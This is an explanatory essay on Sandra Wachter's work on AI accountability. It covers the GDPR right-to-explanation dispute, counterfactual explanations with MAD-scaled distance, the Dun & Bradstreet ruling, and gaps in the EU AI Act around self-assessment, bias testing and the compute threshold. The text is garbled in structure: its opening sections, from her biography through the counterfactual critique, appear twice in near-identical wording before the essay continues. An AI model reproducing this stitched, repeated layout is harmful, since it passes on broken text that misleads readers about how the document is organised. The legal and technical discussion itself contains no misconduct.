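# Sandra Wachter on AI accountability, gaps in EU law and existential risk

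## Who Sandra Wachter is and how she thinks automated decisions should be explained

Sandra Wachter is a legal scholar who studies how law should govern artificial intelligence, data and online platforms. She is Professor of Technology and Regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, and Humboldt Professor at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. She studied at the University of Vienna's law faculty and at Oxford. Her biography in *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy*, a November 2026 seminar notice from the Institute for Ethics in AI, also lists a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and earlier work at the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Austrian Ministry of Health.

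Wachter writes much of her work with co-authors, most often Brent Mittelstadt, who works on the ethics of data, and Chris Russell, a computer scientist. The philosopher Luciano Floridi joined them on some early papers. These papers share the general position that AI companies should be legally accountable for harms their systems already cause.

Three pieces of European law come up repeatedly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data and restricts some fully automated decisions about people. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems and models according to their risk. Product liability law makes producers compensate people injured by defective products, even without proof of fault.

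Wachter first became widely known for arguing that the GDPR did not oblige anyone to explain an automated decision to the person it affected.

### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a "right to explanation", letting people ask why an algorithm had made a decision. Journalists and government bodies repeated the claim. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the GDPR contained no such binding right.

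Their argument depends on separating two things that a lender, say, might explain. One is how its scoring system works in general: what kinds of data it uses, how it sorts people, what a low score leads to. The other is why this applicant got this score, given her own data and the weight each item carried. Before a decision, only the general account is possible. Afterwards a lender could give either. The relevant provisions are these:

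- **Articles 13 and 14** oblige an organisation that controls personal data to notify people when it collects the data, or within a month if the data came from someone else. Where it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, the notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.
- **Article 15** entitles people to the same information, in the same words, whenever they ask for it.
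- **Article 22** gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorising legislation. Under the contract and consent exceptions the organisation must offer safeguards: "at least" human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a chance to contest the decision.
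- **Recital 71**, in the preamble, lists nearly the same safeguards and adds an explanation of the decision reached.

The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, whose recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but create no obligations of their own. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought this placement was deliberate. The European Parliament's 2013 draft put a right to an explanation in the binding article, but the Council's 2014 draft moved it to a recital, and the negotiators kept it there. In their view, Articles 13 and 14 could not provide this right either, because the notice they require comes before any decision has been made.

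Article 15 was a harder case for them because an applicant can invoke it after being refused. They relied on its wording, since "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and on its history. The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR had a similar right of access, which member states had mostly limited to general information about the system. They admitted that the wording alone was not conclusive, and that courts might one day interpret Article 22's safeguards as including a duty to explain. They described the right that the GDPR did grant as a limited "right to be informed".

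The title was a complaint, not a defence of secrecy. The three thought the regulation risked being "toothless" and proposed legislative steps to fix it.

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), thought Wachter's paper did more harm than the claim it set out to correct. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation, whatever one calls it, because they require meaningful information about the logic of a decision. In their view, information is meaningful if it makes sense to the person concerned, presumably someone with no technical training, and lets her do something, such as contest the decision or tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They also predicted that the first company sued under these articles would cite the title of Wachter's paper in its defence.

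Their technical objection is more fundamental. Most machine-learning models are deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, so anyone with a complete account of the system and one person's data can explain that person's decision. Suppose a lender's score is income in thousands of euros minus 10 for each missed payment, and approval requires a score of 30. Anyone who knows the rule can work out any case, so a general explanation of the system also explains each specific decision. (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had conceded this for simple models that are fully disclosed.) But nobody in the dispute thought the GDPR required full disclosure, and an applicant would learn nothing from full disclosure of a neural network with many thousands of weights. The dispute therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful", and Selbst and Powles had the more natural reading of that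 word. An applicant can't do much with the knowledge that the lender considers income and payment history if she doesn't learn how either affected her.

Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, two data protection lawyers, sided with them in SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018). They noted that the words "at least" in Article 22 leave room for further safeguards, including explanation. They also thought both camps were overlooking that the GDPR makes organisations accountable for processing data lawfully and fairly. A lender therefore has to be able to *justify* the rule it applied, since even a clearly explained rule may be unlawful.

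### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter gave her own answer later the same year in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, written with Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). They considered three reasons a refused applicant might want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to find out what to change so that her next application succeeds. They argued that she can do all of these without understanding how the model works internally, if she is told, for example, that the lender refused her because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her the loan at £45,000.

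A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in a person's data that would have produced a different decision. The idea has roots in the philosophy of knowledge. A fact helps explain someone's belief when they would no longer hold it if the fact were different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell treat a model's output in the same way.

They wanted organisations to give such explanations unconditionally, whether the decision was favourable or a refusal, whether or not a human took part, and however minor the effects. The GDPR requires far less than this under any interpretation. In exchange, companies would not have to reveal code or trade secrets.

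Computing a counterfactual turns the training of a model around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the applicant's data, $y'$ for the result she wants and $x'$ for the altered data. The search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

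The squared term penalises missing the wanted result, and $d$ penalises straying from the applicant's real data. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The program solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the prediction is close enough to $y'$. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, which an organisation can offer as a set.

Most of the judgement sits in $d$. As a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed

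$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$. To get it, take the median value of the feature across some reference population, note how far each person lies from that median, and take the median of those gaps. Dividing by it puts euros and missed payments on one scale, where a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, favours answers that alter only a few features, and those make for short sentences.

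In the lender example, an applicant with an income of €32,000 and one missed payment scores 22 and needs 30. An income of €40,000 would bring her to 30, and a clean payment record would bring her to 32. If the MAD is 8 for income (in thousands) and 0.5 for missed payments, the income change has a distance of 8/8 = 1 and the missed payment a distance of 1/0.5 = 2, so the nearest counterfactual is the higher income. If the MAD for missed payments is 2 instead, that distance drops to 0.5 and the explanation becomes her missed payment, even though her file and the lender's rule are the same.

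Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell demonstrated the method on two datasets. In one, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose the data partly because models trained on it show bias against black students. For five students, they asked what changes would have brought the predicted grade to the average. With the MAD-scaled distance, the search changed the test score but not the earlier grades. For the two black students, it also changed their race. One of them would have had an average predicted grade if they had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the LSAT. The first version of the search also gave race impossible values such as 0.1, so a second version allowed only the categories in the data.

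A counterfactual that changes race is useful evidence for someone who suspects discrimination, because it shows that the prediction depended on race for that person. But as Wachter and colleagues acknowledged, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part. To find systematic bias, they recommended large-scale statistics over individual explanations.

The diabetes demonstration used eight variables to predict risk among women of Pima heritage on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculated changes to one or two variables that would give each woman a score of about 0.5. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3, while another would have needed different glucose and insulin levels.

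These results show that the search takes little computation and produces short statements. Neither demonstration tested whether students or patients could use those statements. The three openly accepted that the method treats variables as independent and contains no model of cause and effect. The diabetes case shows this limit, because a woman who changed her insulin level might affect other things too, and her actual risk might not follow the score.

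### Who chooses the nearest change

The best-known criticism centers on the reversal in the lender's example. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that counterfactual explanations are far more complex and subjective than they appear, because each one highlights some features and withholds others. Choosing the nearest change also requires a measure of distance, and they point out that features rarely share a scale.

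Scaling by MAD puts features on a common scale, but MAD measures how much people differ from one another, which has little to do with how hard it is for one person to change. It also depends on the reference population. A lender that computes the MAD for missed payments over all applicants may get 0.5, while one that uses only customers with patchy records may get 2. If more than half of the applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD is zero, and someone has to pick a substitute because the formula divides by it.

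The lender chooses how distance is measured. If it would prefer not to discuss how harshly it treats missed payments, it can choose a measure under which a change in income always counts as the nearest, and every explanation it sends will still be true. This seems to me a more serious problem than the occasional odd result, because the applicant can't notice it from the letter she receives.

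## Who Sandra Wachter is and how she thinks automated decisions should be explained

Sandra Wachter is a legal scholar who studies how law should govern artificial intelligence, data and online platforms. She is Professor of Technology and Regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, and Humboldt Professor at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. She studied at the University of Vienna's law faculty and at Oxford. *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy*, a November 2026 seminar notice from the Institute for Ethics in AI, also lists a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and earlier work at the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Austrian Ministry of Health.

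She writes much of her work with co-authors, most often Brent Mittelstadt, who works on data ethics, and Chris Russell, a computer scientist. The philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote some early papers with her and Mittelstadt. Broadly, she thinks AI companies should be legally accountable for the harms their systems already cause.

Three bodies of European law come up repeatedly in this work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data and restricts some fully automated decisions about people. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. Product liability law makes producers compensate people injured by defective products, without requiring proof of fault.

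One of her earliest widely discussed claims was that the GDPR did not require anyone to explain an automated decision to the person it affected.

### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a "right to explanation", letting people ask why an algorithm had made a decision. Journalists and government bodies made the same claim. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the regulation's text contained no such binding right.

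Their argument depends on separating two things that a lender, say, might explain. One is how its scoring system works in general: what kinds of data it uses, how it sorts people, what a low score leads to. The other is why this applicant got this score, given her own data and the weight each item carried. Before a decision, only the general account is possible. Afterwards a lender could give either. The relevant provisions are these:

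- Articles 13 and 14 oblige an organisation that controls personal data to notify people when it collects the data, or within a month if the data came from someone else. Where it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, the notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.
- Article 15 entitles people to the same information, in the same words, whenever they ask for it.
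- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorising legislation. Under the contract and consent exceptions the organisation must offer safeguards: "at least" human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a chance to contest the decision.
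- Recital 71, in the preamble, lists nearly the same safeguards and adds an explanation of the decision reached.

So the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, whose recitals guide how EU law is interpreted but do not create obligations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought this placement was deliberate. The European Parliament's 2013 draft had put a right to an explanation in the binding article, but the Council's 2014 draft moved it to a recital, and the negotiators kept it there. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 do not provide this right, because the notice they require comes before there is any decision to explain.

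Article 15 was a harder problem for Wachter and her co-authors, since applicants can invoke it after being refused. They relied on its wording, because "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and on the history of a similar right of access in the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. Member states had mostly confined that right to general information about the system. Wachter and her co-authors admitted that the wording alone could not settle the point, and that courts might one day read a duty to explain into Article 22's safeguards. They called what the GDPR did grant a limited "right to be informed".

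Wachter and her two co-authors meant the title as a complaint, not a defence of secrecy. They thought the regulation risked being "toothless" and proposed legislative steps to fix it.

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), found this reply arguably worse than the claim it corrected. They argued that Articles 13 to 15, which require meaningful information about the logic of a decision, create a right to explanation, whatever it is called. In their view, information is meaningful if the person concerned, presumably someone with no technical training, can understand it and use it, for example to contest the decision or tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They also predicted that the first company to defend a case under these articles would cite the title of the paper they were criticizing.

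Selbst and Powles also make a deeper, technical objection, that a complete explanation of a system can explain individual decisions too. Most machine-learning models are deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, so a complete account of the system and one person's data are enough to explain that person's decision. Suppose a lender's score is income in thousands of euros minus 10 for each missed payment, and approval requires a score of at least 30. Anyone who knows this rule and an applicant's data can work out the decision, so the distinction between general and specific explanation disappears. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had conceded this for simple models whose workings a company discloses in full. But neither side thought the GDPR required full disclosure, and for a large neural network it would tell an applicant nothing useful. The dispute therefore depends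 on what counts as "meaningful" information, and Selbst and Powles had the more natural reading. An applicant who learns that the lender considers income and payment history, but not how either affected her, can't do much with that information.

The lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm sided with them in SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018). Moerel and Storm noted that the words "at least" in Article 22 leave room for further safeguards, including explanation. They also thought both camps overlooked that the GDPR makes organisations accountable for processing data lawfully and fairly. A lender therefore has to be able to *justify* the rule it applied, which may be unlawful even if the explanation is perfectly clear.

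### Counterfactual explanations

Later the same year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave their own answer in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They started from the reasons a refused applicant might want an explanation, which were to understand the decision, to contest it, or to find out what to change so that her next application succeeds. For these purposes, they argued, she needs a statement such as "the lender refused you because your income was £30,000, and at £45,000 it would have offered you the loan", and she doesn't need to understand how the model works inside.

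A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in a person's data that would have produced a different decision. The idea draws on the philosophy of knowledge, in which a fact helps explain someone's belief if they would not hold it had the fact been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain a model's output in the same way.

They wanted organisations to give such explanations unconditionally, for favourable decisions as well as refusals, whether or not a human took part, and however minor the effects. This is far more than the GDPR requires under any interpretation. In exchange, companies would not have to reveal how their models work internally.

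Computing a counterfactual turns the training of a model around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the applicant's data, $y'$ for the result she wants and $x'$ for the altered data. The search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

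The squared term penalises missing the wanted result, and $d$ penalises straying from the applicant's real data. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. In practice the program solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the prediction is close enough to $y'$. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, which an organisation can offer as a set.

Most of the judgement sits in $d$. As a sensible first choice, which users should refine for each task, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed

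$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$. To get it, take the median value of the feature across some reference population, note how far each person lies from that median, and take the median of those gaps. Dividing by it puts euros and missed payments on one scale, where a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, favours answers that alter only a few features, and those make for short sentences.

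In the lender example, an applicant with an income of €32,000 and one missed payment scores 22 and needs 30. She would score 30 with an income of €40,000, or 32 with a clean payment record. If the MAD is 8 for income (in thousands) and 0.5 for missed payments, the income change has a distance of 8/8 = 1 and the missed payment a distance of 1/0.5 = 2, so the nearest counterfactual is a higher income. If the MAD for missed payments is 2 instead, that distance drops to 0.5 and the explanation becomes her missed payment, even though her file and the lender's rule are the same.

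Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell demonstrated the method on two datasets. In one, a small neural network with 941 weights predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Models trained on this data are known to show bias against black students. The researchers looked for changes that would have brought five students' predicted grades to the average. With the MAD-scaled distance, the search changed the students' test scores but not their earlier grades. It also changed the race of the two black students. One of them would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the LSAT instead of 28. The first version of the search also produced values for race such as 0.1, which match no category in the data, so a second version allowed only the existing categories.

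That is useful evidence for someone who suspects discrimination. If a counterfactual changes race, the prediction depended on race for that person. But Wachter and colleagues pointed out that race may still have played a part even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. They recommended large-scale statistics over individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

The diabetes demonstration used eight variables to predict risk among women of Pima heritage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and showed which changes to those variables would give each woman a score of about 0.5. Typically, only one or two variables had to change. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3, while another needed different values for both glucose and insulin.

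These results show that the search takes little computation and produces short statements. Neither demonstration tested whether students or patients could use the statements. The three also acknowledged that the method, as used in the diabetes case, treats variables as independent and has no model of cause and effect. A woman who changed her insulin level might change other things too, and her actual risk may not change as the score does.

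### Who chooses the nearest change

The best-known criticism concerns the reversal in the lender's example. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that counterfactual explanations are far more complex and subjective than they appear, and that each one highlights some features while withholding others. Picking the nearest change requires a measure of distance, and they point out that features rarely share a scale.

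Scaling by MAD puts features on a common scale, but MAD measures how much people differ from one another, which has little to do with how hard it is for one person to change. It also depends on the reference population. A lender that computes the MAD of missed payments over all applicants may get 0.5, while one that uses only customers with patchy records may get 2. If more than half of the applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD is zero, and someone has to choose a substitute to avoid dividing by zero.

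The lender chooses how to measure distance. If it would rather not discuss how harshly it treats missed payments, it can choose a measure under which a change in income comes out nearest. Every explanation it sends will be true, and the applicant can't detect the choice from her letter.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell would have the lender send several counterfactuals. That works fairly well here, since only two are worth sending. A model with dozens of features has a great many counterfactuals, and the lender still chooses which to send.

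Nobody can undo a missed payment, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that a single counterfactual may rest on data that are correct but that the person cannot change. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem, 2023) presents software that also handles "algorithmic recourse", meaning explanations whose changes are realistic and actionable. Such explanations are plainly better for someone planning her next application, but they can be worse for someone contesting a refusal. If the missed payment is a clerical error, she needs to hear about it, and a search limited to things she can change would leave it out.

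Babic and Cohen (2024) argue more broadly that prevailing methods of explainable AI often cannot guide action, show the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements of blame. The lender example supports their point about reasons. Even with both counterfactuals, the applicant could work out only that the penalty for a missed payment is equivalent to losing at least €8,000 of income. The real figure is €10,000. She would not know the size of the penalty if she wanted to argue that it was excessive.

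### What the law requires now

Courts began to depart from the 2017 reading of the GDPR before the EU's highest court considered the question. In March 2021, an Amsterdam court required the ride-hailing company Ola under Article 15 to explain the logic behind an automated decision (Mostowy, 2022). The Court of Justice of the European Union then settled the question for the whole EU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

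A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judges call CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and refused to disclose the rest, citing trade secrecy. According to the Vienna court handling the case, the information the agency did give her suggested that her credit was good.

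The judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. The company must set out the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Much like Selbst and Powles, the judges reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

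The 2017 paper's central claim therefore no longer holds as a statement of the law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had allowed that courts might create such a right, but they expected it to come through Article 22, if at all, and argued at length against finding it in Article 15.

The judges were more receptive to counterfactuals. They wrote that a national court could find it sufficiently clear to tell someone how much a variation in her data would have changed the result, which is nearly what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. But a single counterfactual may not be enough, because the judges want people to know which data the company used. A counterfactual about the loan applicant's income would not tell her that missed payments also counted.

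The right still covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, a limit that Wachter and her co-authors criticised in 2017. The Court had already loosened this limit in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further. It covers decisions that an organisation using an AI system in its work (a "deployer") bases on output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including credit scoring, even if a human makes the final decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.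 Legislators thus put into a binding article what they had left in a recital in 2016. This does not refute the 2017 reading, which concerned a different statute, and is much like the reform proposed alongside that reading.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal would rewrite the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a list of conditions under which organisations may make them, and would allow them for contracts even where a human could have decided instead. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had complained that the existing article could mean either a prohibition or only a right to object. The new wording would remove that ambiguity in a way more favourable to automation, while keeping the safeguards that let people request human intervention and contest decisions.

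It is unclear how much individuals can do with any of these rights. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warned of a "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy, because privacy rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the ordinary person. They had argued earlier, in *Slave to the Algorithm*, that a right to explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy for algorithmic harm. A ruling of 19 March 2026 has since limited the right of access further by letting organisations refuse requests made solely to seek compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. CK's case lends some support to Edwards and Veale. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so, although the agency had given her no further information.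 She was still trying to have the ruling enforced in Vienna when the Court of Justice sent its answers back there in February 2025.

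## Where Wachter finds gaps in the EU's AI and liability laws

CK could demand an explanation only once a company had turned her down. The AI Act mostly applies earlier, by setting conditions that a system must meet before it goes on sale. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) concluded that companies would mostly check their own compliance with those conditions. She also thought that two draft liability directives, which concern compensation after something has gone wrong, would miss a huge range of severe harms. She wrote the essay alone, but some of its findings come from joint work.

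### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a "provider", and the employers who buy it are "deployers". Employment is one of eight areas in which the Act counts AI as high-risk. The European Commission's 2021 draft would have made the software high-risk for that reason alone.

Article 6(3) of the final text lets a provider exempt its own system from the high-risk rules if it decides that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. Two further exemptions cover systems that improve work a human has already finished and systems that look for patterns in past human decisions. Wachter finds these exemptions vague and far-reaching. A provider that uses one can start selling its system straight away.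 Under the 2024 text, it must register the system in a public database, but it only has to share its reasoning with an authority that asks for it.

The exemptions don't cover the ranking software. Systems that profile people are always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their personal data to predict how well they would do a job is profiling. The exemptions do fit a program that converts CVs to a single format or flags missing certificates. Wachter gives the profiling rule one sentence, so her account makes the loophole for hiring seem wider than it is. Cases between these two are doubtful. For example, a provider might say that its program matches documents to job descriptions and doesn't evaluate anyone, and nobody has to agree with that before the program goes on sale.

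A provider that accepts that its software is high-risk must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The details are supposed to come from "harmonised standards", technical documents that two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a system which meets the standards complies with the Act. Independent bodies check AI in products such as medical devices and toys, but the maker of hiring software checks its own system, keeps the results private and attaches the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU law.

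Wachter points out that industry representatives fill most of the seats on the committees that write these standards, while civil society organisations often attend as non-voting observers. Companies therefore certify their own compliance with rules that their industry helped to write. She also doubted that committees of engineers would settle ethical questions, such as how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

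That prediction is still untested because almost none of the standards exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality.

The last step falls to the employer, as the system's deployer. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights. A city council that uses the ranking software must do this, but a supermarket chain that runs it on far more applicants need not, because the duty covers private companies only if they provide public services or use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The chain still has to oversee the system and keep records. This is the plainest gap in this part of the essay,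 and it remains open. Wachter weakens her complaint a little, though, by doubting that such assessments would achieve much in private companies, which are mostly not bound by fundamental rights.

Wachter does give the AI Act credit for some late additions. A rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority and ask for an explanation under Article 86.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for hiring software and the other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. Providers can sell ranking software for sixteen more months without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, so this gap has widened, at least for now.

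Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and demands too much of the companies behind them. She had hoped the Omnibus would reduce these requirements substantially, but she considers its changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only gained time. Wachter would want the opposite reform, but the Omnibus delays the main rules and leaves them in place, so neither gets the change she wants.

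### Bias without a measure

Article 10 requires the provider of the ranking software to examine its training data for bias and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce it. The data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Wachter thinks these are reasonable aims, but the article doesn't define bias or give a way of measuring it. It also doesn't set an acceptable level of bias or specify what a provider must do about bias it can't remove.

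Whether hiring software passes a bias test can depend on what the test measures. Suppose an employer's managers used to hire 60 of every 100 qualified men and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women, and the software learns to pick exactly the people they would have picked. The software passes one common kind of test, which counts how often it departs from past decisions, because it never departs from them for either sex. It fails a test that compares selection rates, because it picks 60% of the qualified men and 30% of the equally qualified women.

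In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell concluded that 13 of 20 popular fairness metrics do not meet the standards of EU and UK non-discrimination law. One reason, Wachter explains in the essay, is that most of the tests come from the United States, where the law is fundamentally different. Another, as the example shows, is that a test that treats past decisions as correct will pass a system that repeats any discrimination in them. The figure of 13 is based on the three scholars' legal analysis, not on court rulings, and it doesn't measure how often companies use those metrics.

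Choosing a metric that measures outcomes doesn't solve everything either. In a 2023 paper that Mittelstadt led, the same three researchers found that methods for enforcing equal results between groups often work by "levelling down". For example, a model might detect 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 80% in another, and a developer might retrain it to equalise the two rates and end up with 78% for both. The model would then pass the test but miss 120 more of every 1,000 cancers in the first group and 20 more in the second. A provider could do this in good faith while following what Article 10 appears to require.

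The article's failure to name a test can fairly be defended. Wachter herself holds that the right test depends on the sector, the application and the country, and a statute that named one metric would get many cases wrong. This supports putting the detail in standards, which brings the problem back to CEN and CENELEC. She proposes presuming that data and models are biased until the provider shows otherwise, and requiring the provider to publish its test results. This would put pressure on providers, but they would still need to know which test to pass. She admits that the approach would be "still ambiguous".

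### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. All providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

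Wachter considers compute an unworkable proxy for danger. Models below the compute threshold also produce false information and biased output, and she cites racist and sexist text from one made by the German company Aleph Alpha. She expected more efficient training to let small models rival GPT-4, which was then one of the few models above the threshold. Image and video models may use a great deal of compute without being any more dangerous than text models. The threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it.

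The first objection assumes that the upper tier should catch biased and false output, and the Act's preamble does list discriminatory and false content among systemic risks. But the Commission treats the tier as one for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. If that is its purpose, a small model that produces racist text is a reason to strengthen the basic duties rather than to move the threshold. The objection about efficiency is stronger because it applies whatever the tier's purpose.

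The Commission replies that compute only creates a presumption. Its *General FAQ* explains that a provider can contest the label, that the Commission can give the label to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and that it must adjust the threshold as technology develops. Wachter knew about these powers and wants the Commission to use them to lower the threshold and add a criterion based on the number of users. Compute has one practical advantage over the number of users, which can be counted only after release. A company can estimate compute before training ends, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

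She also asked about distillation, in which a company trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and whether the small model's own training counts or the original's. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly answer this. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the compute behind the original counts when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose at all. That test has a much lower indicative threshold of $10^{23}$ operations. It would be strange to apply a different rule at $10^{25}$, but that is an inference. The guidelines also count compute spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act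 authoritatively.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. This supports Wachter's general point that compute is a poor guide to capability. It does not show that any of these models falls outside the EU's upper tier, because $10^{26}$ is ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, for example, would be below $10^{26}$ but still at three times the EU's threshold.

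Anthropic's figures make the EU's choice look better than the American one. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a threshold at that level can miss capable models. Since June 2026 the company has instead recommended $10^{25}$, the EU's figure, which he expects to bring more Claude models under regulation. In 2024 Wachter had listed Claude among the models that the EU's threshold would leave out. Her worry could still come true. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a model as capable as one that takes $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations today would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years, unless the Commission had moved it.

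### Lead in the well

Wachter's more fundamental objection is that these rules mostly require companies to disclose information. She compares this to telling each household in a village that the well contains high levels of lead and letting it install a filter if it wants one. She would instead set a limit on lead and clean the well. The Act takes the disclosure approach to energy use, for example, by requiring providers to report how much a model consumes without setting a maximum.

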